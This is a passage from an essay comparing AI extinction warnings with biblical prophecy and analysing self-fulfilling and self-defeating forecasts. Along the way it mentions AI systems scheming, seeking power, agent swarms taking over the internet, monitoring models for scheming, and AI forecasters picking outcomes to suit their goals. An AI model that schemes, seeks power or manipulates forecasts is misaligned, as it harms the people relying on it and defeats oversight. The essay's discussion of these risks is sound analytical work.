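The article uses close reading, in the manner of biblical exegesis. The researchers started with speakers who appeared widely in the international press in 2023, went from there to older and newer material, and searched for texts that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times". They also chose texts that illustrated the rhetoric they wanted to study, and they say they did not aim to be comprehensive. The article can therefore show that some statements about AI resemble biblical ones, but not how common the resemblance is, because the researchers deliberately looked for apocalyptic language.

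Some of the paper's parallels with biblical prophecy are good. Harari warns that AI could extinguish consciousness and leave the universe in "utter darkness", which the paper compares to Jeremiah 4's vision of a ruined earth under dark heavens. Other parallels are weak. Altman tells an interviewer what "we'll see in the coming years" in the search engine market, and the paper connects this with the Hebrew words for a prophet that mean "seer". It concedes that the phrase may sound commonplace, but argues that the public treats Altman as someone who can see the future. When Harari denies being a prophet, the paper points out that Amos denied it too. If both claiming and denying the role count as prophetic, it is hard to see what a speaker could say that would count against the theory.

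Their most useful remark is that a prophet's presence in the Bible "was a reason for hope", even when he spoke of destruction. It meant that God still cared about the people, and that they might avert the catastrophe or at least some might survive it. They suggest reading Harari this way, because he describes what AI might do "if we mishandle it". Talbert read Nineveh's forty days' notice much the same way.

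But the hope doesn't transfer easily to AI. A biblical prophet spoke for the God who was making the threat and could withdraw it, so his arrival told people something about God's intentions. Yudkowsky doesn't speak for a superintelligence, so his warning is a reason for hope only if somebody can act on it. Lagerkvist and colleagues acknowledge that AI's prophets have no god behind them, yet they later suggest that the prophets' existence is reassuring because it means that "AI wants to communicate".

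The paper also merges prophecy with apocalypse. It defines apocalypse as a revelation of coming salvation and judgment, citing Daniel and 4 Ezra among its examples, but then illustrates the "apocalyptic imaginary" with the prophets Jeremiah and Amos. This is partly justified, because Kurzweil does foretell an end followed by a new age, as an apocalyptic writer would. But it hides the most important difference between warnings, which is whether the outcome is conditional or fixed. The paper quotes Yudkowsky's "If we go ahead on this everyone will die" as part of an apocalyptic story without discussing the "if" or the measures he demanded.

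They end with the biblical tests for false prophets and conclude that true AI prophets "will be revealed only once their predictions come true". This is the test from Deuteronomy, without the exception for threats that Maimonides and the elders at Jeremiah's trial recognised. Under this test, Yudkowsky's warning of extinction could be proved right only once everyone was dead, and he would be a false prophet if a campaign to prevent the disaster succeeded.

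### The charge that warnings sell the product

Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, is more interested in how the warnings affect people who hear them. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, he recalls a story by Arthur C. Clarke in which a telephone network becomes conscious and humanity dies out. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, later said the story inspired him. Johnson also describes Amazon's Super Bowl commercial for Alexa+, in which the assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways.

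Johnson draws on two sets of critics. In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accept that some people who warn of extinction are sincere, but say others use the danger as "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract money for their companies or research centres. Their slogan is "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* had already made a similar charge against OpenAI, saying "The paranoia is the marketing."

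The science writer Adam Becker makes a broader accusation in "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *The Atlantic* (the title appears in Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*). He argues that people who predict destruction serve the same interests as people who predict salvation. As Johnson presents the argument, the prophet of doom is like Jonah, whose prediction only made his hearers more devoted.

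The comparison is clever, but it leaves out that devotion helped the Ninevites because the God they turned to had made the threat and could call it off. People who hear that AI could kill everyone and become more devoted to building it are moving closer to a danger that their devotion can't avert. If Becker is right about the audience, the warning has the opposite effect to Jonah's.

There is evidence that warnings have drawn a few important people into building AI. Transformer's *Book Review* says Yudkowsky's warnings proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating", and mentions the young Greg Brockman in the next sentence. According to The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025), Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Altman credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is serious evidence against simply trusting warnings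 to work, but it doesn't show how many people the same warnings put off, or whether someone else would have founded such companies a little later.

Johnson notices that both religious and AI doomsayers tend to include an "if" clause. In his AI version, people will be spared *if* developers align AI with human values, so developers conclude that they need more money and effort. This fairly describes warnings about how to build AI. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares's warning badly, because a developer who accepted their "if" would have to stop.

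### How the warners reply

Bender and Hanna recommend ignoring both the utopian and the apocalyptic forecasts and attending to the harms AI does now. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares responds to a related suggestion, that people who fear superintelligence should instead talk about job losses or bioterrorism because these sound more respectable. He argues that this would be dishonest, that listeners would notice, and that it wouldn't work, since measures against faked videos, for example, don't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. He writes that society won't stop a "reckless suicide race" if it doesn't know the race is happening.

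His evidence that frankness works comes from his own meetings. He recalls dinners where people tactfully raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official said he was more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes everyone out. These anecdotes are some evidence, but politicians who accept a dinner invitation from people concerned about AI are not a random sample. Hendrycks replied more simply, telling Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

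Neither reply deals with the accusation about motives, and perhaps neither needs to. A company's warning about its own product may be a boast, but the danger is still worth testing, so critics who want to dismiss it have to argue about the technology. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* does so. It responds to several Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years, and it argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to create superintelligent AI. If Newport is right, there is no extinction to avert, whatever the employees' motives were.

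Russell answers the charge that extinction warnings are advertising by citing the developers' own warnings in defense of the 2025 statement. He says the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction "according to its developers", and asks whether adequate safety measures are too much to ask. Even if a company leader warns of extinction to impress investors, his opponents can quote him in support of a ban.

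### When the person warning is also building it

Unlike Jonah, who could only warn Nineveh, Altman and Amodei control some of the conduct they warn about, so we can compare what they ask of others with what they do themselves. Landymore (2026) alludes sarcastically to Altman's control, writing "If only there was someone who could do something about it" in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

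The joke is unfair if one company's halt would only let a less careful one take the lead. OpenAI says this is why it wants shared rules, and that it paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A leader can sincerely believe that everyone should stop and that stopping alone would be useless, but someone who never meant to stop could say the same thing.

A company's unilateral concessions are therefore better evidence than its proposals for the whole industry. On 30 November, the day Altman and Brockman published their post, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait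 of 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 pause letter, finds the offer absurdly small. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure, and says the driver needs to stop the car. He supposes it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks.

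Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a first small step, so the objection is that it is too small, not that it breaks a promise. It would be reasonable for someone who thinks the odds are good and wants time to improve the safeguards, but it would make no sense for someone who believed the next few models might kill everyone. The waiting period fits the moderate danger Amodei describes much better than the near-certain one Yudkowsky describes.

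Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the announcement. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that they rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading after it. The rise slightly supports the charge that the warning was advertising, because a warning that raises the share price is not much of a sacrifice. But one morning's trading can't show why Amodei made the announcement, and investors may have welcomed the safeguards themselves.

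## What statements of near-certain doom say

Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI, Kraus reports. Critics call statements like this fatalistic, and they do sound as if the speaker has given up. But people use the word for three different claims:

1. Someone will build superintelligence, whatever anyone does to stop it.
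2. If someone builds superintelligence, it will kill everyone.
3. People will not do what is needed in time.

A speaker can believe any one of these without believing the other two.

### Who makes which claim

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei claimed that someone will build powerful AI regardless, which is what he meant by "turbulent and inevitable". He wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because the formula for building it is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He suggested that powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, or perhaps since people learned to control fire.

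Yudkowsky and Soares claim, in a sentence Kraus quotes, that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their book's title makes the same conditional claim. They expect companies to build superintelligence eventually if nobody intervenes, but they propose a treaty because they think governments could intervene.

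Their confidence rests on the argument that only a narrow range of outcomes is safe. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years exactly eight whales will exist, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end this way and hundreds that don't, but that wouldn't make the chances about even. The outcome is too specific to happen unless something powerful steers towards it. They think a future in which a superintelligence treats people well is similarly specific, and that developers have very little ability to steer towards it with present methods.

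Kraus replies that developers have more control than this suggests. The book compares training an AI to natural selection, but evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, test the results and make changes. He also doubts that a hostile system would necessarily win, since cheap language models could monitor it for signs of scheming. He concludes that near-certainty is premature, but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

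Yudkowsky claimed that people won't respond in time when he announced in April 2022 that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". Some people hold this view without being sure that superintelligence would be deadly. The reviewers in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* say they can't comfortably judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but they are less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that people can delay it until alignment is guaranteed.

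None of the three claims alone makes extinction inevitable. People may still be able to make superintelligence safe even if someone will certainly build it, or to prevent anyone from building it even if it would certainly kill everyone. A speaker who says people can do neither has announced a fixed end. A speaker who says that people won't respond is predicting their choice, as God did when he told Ezekiel that Israel would refuse to listen, and people can still prove that prediction wrong.

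### Ninety per cent and ten per cent

Two speakers with the same P(doom) can disagree about whether action would help, as the earlier example of 86 per cent showed. A speaker with a very high figure can even see more room for action than one with a low figure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a speaker thinks that someone is 95 per cent likely to build superintelligence, and that everyone is 95 per cent likely to die if this happens. Ignoring other routes to extinction, her P(doom) is

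0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90.

She also thinks that a treaty would cut the chance of anyone building it to 30 per cent. With the treaty, her P(doom) would be

0.30 × 0.95 ≈ 0.29.

In her view, signing the treaty would cut the risk by more than sixty percentage points, which is more good than most self-described optimists think any policy could do.

A second speaker puts P(doom) at 10 per cent and thinks no treaty, law or research programme could change it. He is the fatalist of the two, although he will sound much more cheerful in an interview.

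A P(doom) figure also depends on what the speaker assumes. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, complains on her blog, *worldspiritsockpuppet*, that people usually mean the probability of doom on the current trajectory, and that it is unclear whether that trajectory includes their own actions. One reader replied that his figure accounts for how he expects company leaders to react to new evidence. He thinks unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk.

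This ambiguity affects the number that Yudkowsky gave Roose. If he meant 99.5 per cent all things considered, he had to be at least that sure that someone would build superintelligence, and at least that sure that Roose would then die, because the product of two probabilities can't be larger than either. But if he meant the chance on the present course, he could also have believed that a treaty would save Roose's life.

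### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky came closest to announcing a fixed end in a post on the forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He presented "death with dignity" as his institute's new strategy. In a passage that Kraus quotes, he wrote that survival was "unattainable". He therefore proposed that people who had been trying to save humanity should help it die with slightly more dignity.

The post includes versions of all three claims. Yudkowsky thought that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence or would find out in time. He expected managers to ignore warning signs because rival projects were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both listened and stopped, he wrote, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Someone who read only these passages would reasonably conclude that he was predicting a fixed apocalypse.

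But Yudkowsky then defined dignity as a gain in humanity's *log odds* of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a project raises the chance of survival from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. The odds go from 1:99 to 2:98, and the log odds from about −6.63 to −5.61, a gain of about one bit of dignity. Raising the chance from 50 to 51 per cent would add only about 0.06 of a bit, though the increase is also one percentage point.

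Someone who cared only about the expected number of lives saved would value the two projects equally. Yudkowsky chose the logarithmic scale partly for morale. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes him saying that it is hard to stay motivated when doubling humanity's chances only takes them "from 0% to 0%". On his scale, this doubling counts as a full bit. The scale also shows how separate efforts could add up. Starting from 1 per cent, between six and seven doublings of the odds would give humanity an even chance of survival.

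The definition also shows that Yudkowsky did not mean "unattainable" literally. A probability of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity, which no project could raise by even one bit, so the measure makes sense only if survival is possible. His zeros must be very small numbers that he rounded down.

He also rejected the idea that his readers should stop fighting. When an imagined questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death instead of fighting a hopeless battle, he answers "Don't be ridiculous" and asks how that would increase the log odds of survival.

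Buber thought a prophet's announcement of certain disaster contained a hidden alternative, and this post states one openly. Yudkowsky says that people who earned enough dignity might, in principle, not die at all, but he immediately tells readers not to set their hearts on it. Buber's prophet expects despair to bring about the turning that saves people, while Yudkowsky expected people to try, improve their odds somewhat and die anyway.

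### What the post's defenders and critics made of it

The post's date, April 1, caused confusion. The last imagined question is whether the post is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before telling readers to work out for themselves what is true. Ladish points out that he had talked about dying with dignity many times in conversations in late 2021, so the idea predates the post.

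A colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. The colleague wrote that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes, and that the rest honestly expressed how bad Yudkowsky thought the situation was, though his figure of 0 per cent was colloquial. The colleague added that the institute had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share his outlook. In a survey about a year earlier, five of them had put the danger at between 66 and 98 per cent.

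The colleague also explained in a later comment that the "miracle" Yudkowsky hoped for was a pleasant surprise that showed his picture of the problem to be wrong, which need not be wildly improbable. People could prepare for one by training research teams now, so that the teams would be ready to use any new idea. This is a plan for acting under very poor odds, and a fatalist would have no reason to make one.

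Ladish accepts the strategy but objects to the name. He says that when he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, and he associates the phrase with accepting death peacefully. He prefers "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly and tries to limit the damage will almost always still lose, so a better player works out which cards could still win the game, however unlikely they are to come up, and plays as if one of them will.

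Ladish acknowledges that the image might encourage people to bet on a comforting but improbable scheme. He answers that they first have to find a real out, and that if they have none, their job is to look for one. This is close to what Yudkowsky had said. They disagree about which words keep people working, and the comments under the original post suggest that readers differ too. One commenter said the slogan amounted to giving up, while another said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.

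### From the post to the book

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were describing a way to avoid extinction. In *Are you just pessimistic?* they write that people can "hit the brakes" on AI, and that this might be enough to give humanity a good future. Ethics Unwrapped notes that the last chapter of their book is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope". The treaty they propose would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

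Kraus writes that Yudkowsky's pessimism has remained stable since 2022. This is true of what he expects if someone builds superintelligence with present methods. But in the post, restraint by the leading companies would only delay the disaster by about a year, because another company would carry on, whereas in the book, governments could prevent it by making everyone stop.

The audience also changed. The post was mainly for people already worried about AI who wanted to know how to carry on, while the book is for members of the public, who might pressure their governments. Yudkowsky may still think survival unlikely, since in March 2023 he wanted a worldwide ban and still expected everyone to die. But the book meets the definition of a prophetic warning much more clearly than the post does, because it tells people what they could do to save themselves.

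### Amodei's charge

*Doomerism* is a mostly hostile name for the view that AI will probably or certainly destroy humanity. Amodei tells readers to avoid it. He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and for thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". In a footnote he says that prophecies of salvation and doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

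He is thinking particularly of 2023 and 2024, when he says some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. They used language that reminded people of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without enough evidence. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that the subject became so polarised that governments could do little about it.

Amodei calls the belief false for a technical reason. Pessimists argue that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, because power helps with almost any task. He says they mistake a "vague conceptual argument" for proof. In his company's research, models pick up many humanlike motivations from human writing and do not pursue a single goal with perfect consistency. He accepts a more moderate argument that the danger is real but not certain, because models behave in strange ways and some of that behaviour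 could become both persistent and destructive.

His claim that the belief is self-fulfilling is plausible if the belief makes people give up. If enough people think nothing can help and stop trying, a disaster they could have prevented may happen. But someone who believes superintelligence would kill everyone *if* anyone built it has a strong reason to stop people from building it. If that person succeeds, the belief will have made the disaster less likely.

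The charge applies quite well to Amodei's own claim that the technology is inevitable, because companies that expect a race have a reason to speed up.

Amodei's position has since changed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 he called for a slowdown and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly said they agreed with Amodei.

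Three rivals can agree that they should slow down without doing so, and their agreement doesn't bind the authoritarian countries that Amodei was worried about in January. He also still calls a complete halt infeasible. But the episode is evidence against the idea that nobody can influence the pace of development, because the people who set much of that pace were saying publicly that it should change.

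### Mowshowitz's answer

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur. He says that calling people quasi-religious lowers their status without answering their arguments, and that any plain description of very powerful AI will sound like science fiction. He also finds the complaint somewhat hypocritical coming from the head of a company named Anthropic, in an essay that opens with a scene from *Contact*, Carl Sagan's story about aliens.

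Unlike Amodei, he blames the backlash on a coordinated effort by people with power and money at stake, and on the passage of time, since people tend to conclude that the warnings were overblown when no catastrophe has happened yet. He admits that the worried side made mistakes, including the 2023 pause letter, but he thinks most people on that side showed extraordinary restraint. The two explanations are compatible, and neither man offers much evidence for his.

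Mowshowitz is more persuasive when he defends the argument about power. Amodei says it assumes an AI obsessed with a single goal. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the example of an AI that wants only paperclips is a teaching device. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would have just as much use for power. This answers Amodei's objection about the number of goals, but it doesn't show that real models will seek power or that none of the hundred things would be human welfare.

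He also quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said that people should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario unless they had sufficient evidence otherwise. In the 2026 essay, Amodei says that much more significant action will depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". Two people could agree that the risk is 20 per cent and still disagree about whether a company must show that its work is safe or its critics must show that it isn't, and accusing one of them of doomerism wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

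Mowshowitz says the present path is likely to kill literally everyone, but he doesn't hold or defend the belief that doom is inevitable. He writes that if AI doesn't get out of control, "it will be because we acted wisely and stopped it from happening". If Amodei's charge covers only people who think doom is inevitable, it doesn't apply to Mowshowitz or to most of the prominent people who warn of extinction. If it covers anyone who thinks doom is likely and says so bluntly, Amodei would need a separate argument that they are wrong or do harm.

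### Does honesty require it?

People who make very bleak forecasts often defend them as honest. A host of the podcast *Bankless* introduced an interview with Yudkowsky by comparing his frankness to that of a doctor telling a patient that an illness is terminal, according to the *Full Transcript*. The host found the conversation "bereft of hope" but was grateful for it.

Yudkowsky gives a fuller defence in "Death with Dignity". An imagined questioner suggests telling everyone that things are fine, so that they stay calm and don't get in the way. He answers that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they say, and they would find it harder to work together. He adds that he had tried for years not to panic people, and it hadn't helped. The colleague who wrote the clarification argued that a high P(doom) and a low one are both claims about the world, so people should not need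 a better excuse to announce the high one.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a forecaster to understate the danger for the sake of morale, but it doesn't show that the forecast is correct, since people can be sincerely wrong. The comparison with a doctor is also imperfect because, unlike the course of a tumour, the chance of a treaty depends on whether enough people think one is possible.

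Honesty also requires more than a number. If a speaker thinks everyone will probably die but that a treaty would probably prevent it, and he tells an audience only that they are going to die, he leaves out the part they could act on. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky gave both the warning and a way to prevent the outcome, but in his remark to Roose, at least as Kraus reports it, he gave only the number.

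### Living with the expectation

In the past two years, people who expect a catastrophe have also written about how to live in the meantime. Like Daniel and 4 Ezra, their writing is mostly for readers who already share that expectation, but it doesn't describe a fixed timetable.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) compares expecting doom to having a terminally ill relative, except that the illness affects everyone. The writer had recently become a parent and was not sure that the child would reach adolescence. The writer advises people to accept the grief but not the situation. They should let themselves feel awful, enjoy meals and music anyway, and keep working in case they are mistaken and there is a way through. The writer calls this "creating space for miracles" and does not think a good person would retire to the countryside.

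In *dying with whimsy*, the writer expects AI to transform the world radically within one to four years, but puts the chance of doom at about even and calls estimates below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent overconfident. The writer advises readers to do whatever useful work they can find, and also to take the trip, sing the karaoke and wear the cat ears they have always wanted to wear. The writer feels that people without positions of influence have little individual control over what happens. This view is milder than fatalism, since millions of such people may be able to do a great deal together.

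One commenter liked the post but worried that talking about doom as if it were nearly certain is counterproductive. The commenter wrote that people should prepare emotionally for a disaster while staying motivated to prevent it. The post's title suggests more certainty than the writer claims.

*You will be OK* reassures the same readers by arguing that AI will most likely improve life enormously for the vast majority of people. Its title overstates the case in the opposite direction. In an addendum dated 1 January 2026, the writer explained that the title did not mean every reader would be OK, and that nobody could guarantee AI would not be catastrophic.

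*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* also describes a temptation to exaggerate. Its writer thinks there may be a 3 or 5 per cent chance that things go well by luck, and finds that uncertainty harder to live with than believing that doom is certain. Bad news also hurts less when there is no hope left. The writer therefore feels some pressure to raise P(doom) for comfort, and tries to resist it.

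## The theory of predictions that defeat themselves

When Amodei called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, he used a term that the American sociologist Robert Merton coined. Merton (1948) explains it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days the bank really can't pay.

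A self-fulfilling prediction, as Merton describes it, starts out false but becomes true because people believe it and change their behaviour. If a rumour that a bank will fail ruins the bank, the man who started the rumour can point to the ruin as proof that he was right, although the bank would have survived for years without him. This happens only in human affairs; predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

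Another of his examples resembles the AI race. Two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Both pile up weapons, and the expectation of war helps to cause one. Forecasts of technical progress can work the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company thought it would fall behind if it didn't meet the target.

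In a footnote Merton mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true. Later writers call this a self-defeating prediction. Jonah's oracle to Nineveh is the best-known example.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists other names for Merton's idea, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, Oedipus's parents abandon him as a baby because they hear that he will kill his father. He therefore doesn't recognise his father when they meet, and kills him. The parents bring about the disaster by trying to prevent it, not by giving up hope. Something similar may have happened to Yudkowsky, if his warnings helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

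### Can a public forecast come true?

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody can publish a correct forecast of what people will do if they react to forecasts. He thought any economic forecast with enough authority would change people's behaviour and so make itself wrong.

Two papers published in 1954 showed that predictions don't always defeat themselves. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect because nobody else hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. For instance, a pollster who knows that some voters will switch to whichever candidate is leading can adjust the forecast before publishing it.

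Let p be the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome after people have reacted to it, also between 0 and 1. A *fixed point* is a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to its publication:

R(p) = p.

If R is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast never cause a sudden jump in the outcome, it has at least one fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why with a drawing. It shows a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The graph of R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at least once, and wherever they meet, the forecast comes true.

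This proves that a correct forecast exists, but to find it, a forecaster would still need to know how people will react. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the result has survived attacks on its mathematics, but that some social scientists think it rarely applies because they doubt that people react so smoothly. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

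Many political decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to sign a treaty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Policy makers impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large wave is above 50 per cent, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast above 50 per cent is wrong because distancing prevents the wave, and a forecast of 50 per cent or less is wrong because nobody acts and the wave comes. No published number can be correct, a problem known as the "prophet's dilemma". But if the chance that policy makers act rose smoothly with the forecast, even very steeply, there would be a fixed point again.

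### A warning that changes the risk

Here is an invented example of how this might work for a warning of extinction. The risk is 90 per cent if nobody acts, and people work harder to reduce it when they hear a higher figure. If a forecaster whom everyone trusts announces the probability p, the true probability becomes

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

A forecaster who privately estimates 0.9 is right as long as she says nothing. If she publishes that figure, people act, the risk falls to 0.18, and she is wrong. Announcing 0.8 reduces the risk to 0.26. To find a number that will still be correct after she has published it, she must solve

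p = 0.9 − 0.8p,

which gives p = 0.5. This is the only fixed point. She could also find it on paper by trial and error. If she starts with 0.8, works out the resulting risk, and treats that as her next forecast, she gets 0.26, 0.69, 0.35, 0.62 and so on, with each number closer to 0.5 than the last. The method works here because the risk always changes by less than the forecast does.

Now suppose that people despair if they hear a figure above 0.8. They stop trying, and the risk returns to 0.9.

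| Announced risk | Resulting risk if nobody despairs | Resulting risk if people despair above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

There are now two fixed points, 0.5 and 0.9. If the forecaster announces 0.9, her figure will be right, but only because people heard it and gave up. Announcing 0 also leaves the risk at 0.9, since people who think they are safe do nothing.

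### The conflict between accuracy and effect

When people can despair, the most protective announcement in the example is 0.8, which is inaccurate. The two accurate announcements, 0.5 and 0.9, leave people in more danger. A forecaster who wants to save lives would therefore choose a different number from one who wants to be right.

Rewarding accuracy can make this conflict worse. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasters, penalises them by the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the expected penalty is 0.25 for announcing 0.5, 0.48 for announcing 0.8, and only 0.09 for announcing 0.9, so the forecast that makes everyone despair gets the best grade. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules don't always reward correct forecasts when the forecasts affect the outcome.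 *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers this problem for AI models that make predictions, and describes procedures that lead a model to a fixed point without letting it choose the one that suits its goals.

A forecaster who wants to save lives might conclude that she should announce 0.8, the highest figure people can hear without despairing. But 0.81 would be disastrous, and nobody knows where the limit is for a real audience. It probably differs from person to person. The example also assumes that people believe her. If they discover that she chooses numbers for their effect, they will discount the next one. Yudkowsky argued that nobody could learn anything from good people who told reassuring lies, and the same applies to frightening lies.

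She can avoid the conflict by stating a condition. In the example, "The risk is 0.9 if nothing changes" is true however people react. If they act and the risk falls to 0.26, it would still have been 0.9 had they done nothing. Boeken and colleagues resolve the prophet's dilemma in the same way. Their forecaster predicts a wave of Covid-19 without social distancing and no wave with it. Both predictions are correct, and policy makers can see from them what to do. Climate scientists already publish such forecasts, giving future temperatures for several levels of pollution.

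The condition has to cover every way the announcement could affect the outcome. Suppose the forecaster says the risk is 0.9 without a treaty. Companies might respond by improving their safeguards or by racing harder, and the risk would change even if no government signed anything. The condition "if nothing changes" avoids this problem but doesn't tell people what to change. A more useful warning would give one figure for the present course and others for particular policies, and explain what each assumes.

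*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, warns that people who trust a gloomy forecast may decide that effort is pointless and so make the forecast come true. To reduce this danger, it suggests wording such as "if no action is taken, then ..." instead of fatalistic assertions.

If people heed a conditional warning, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so it is hard to judge whether the warning averted a disaster. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with elections, in which a betting market gives one outcome an 85 per cent chance and the other happens. The market may simply have been wrong, or the high odds may have helped cause the unlikely result by making one side complacent and the other more determined.

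### Jonas defends the alarmists

The German philosopher Hans Jonas gave a well-known defence of self-defeating warnings in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (English edition, 1984). He argued that modern technology has such large consequences that people have a duty to anticipate them. In a passage quoted in Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Jonas writes that "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He adds that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

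The elders who defended Jeremiah had made much the same argument about Micah. Jonas says "may", since alarmists can also be wrong because there was never any danger.

### Knowing without believing

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who taught at the École Polytechnique and Stanford, thinks there is a paradox in Jonas's idea. Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015) quotes a passage in which he names it after both Jonas and Jonah. A prophet of doom must foretell a catastrophe as part of an unavoidable future in order to prevent it. Dupuy called his solution "enlightened doomsaying" in a 2002 French book, since published in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. According to Childs's *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’* (2025), he says that predictions of catastrophe must be made "so that they will not come true".

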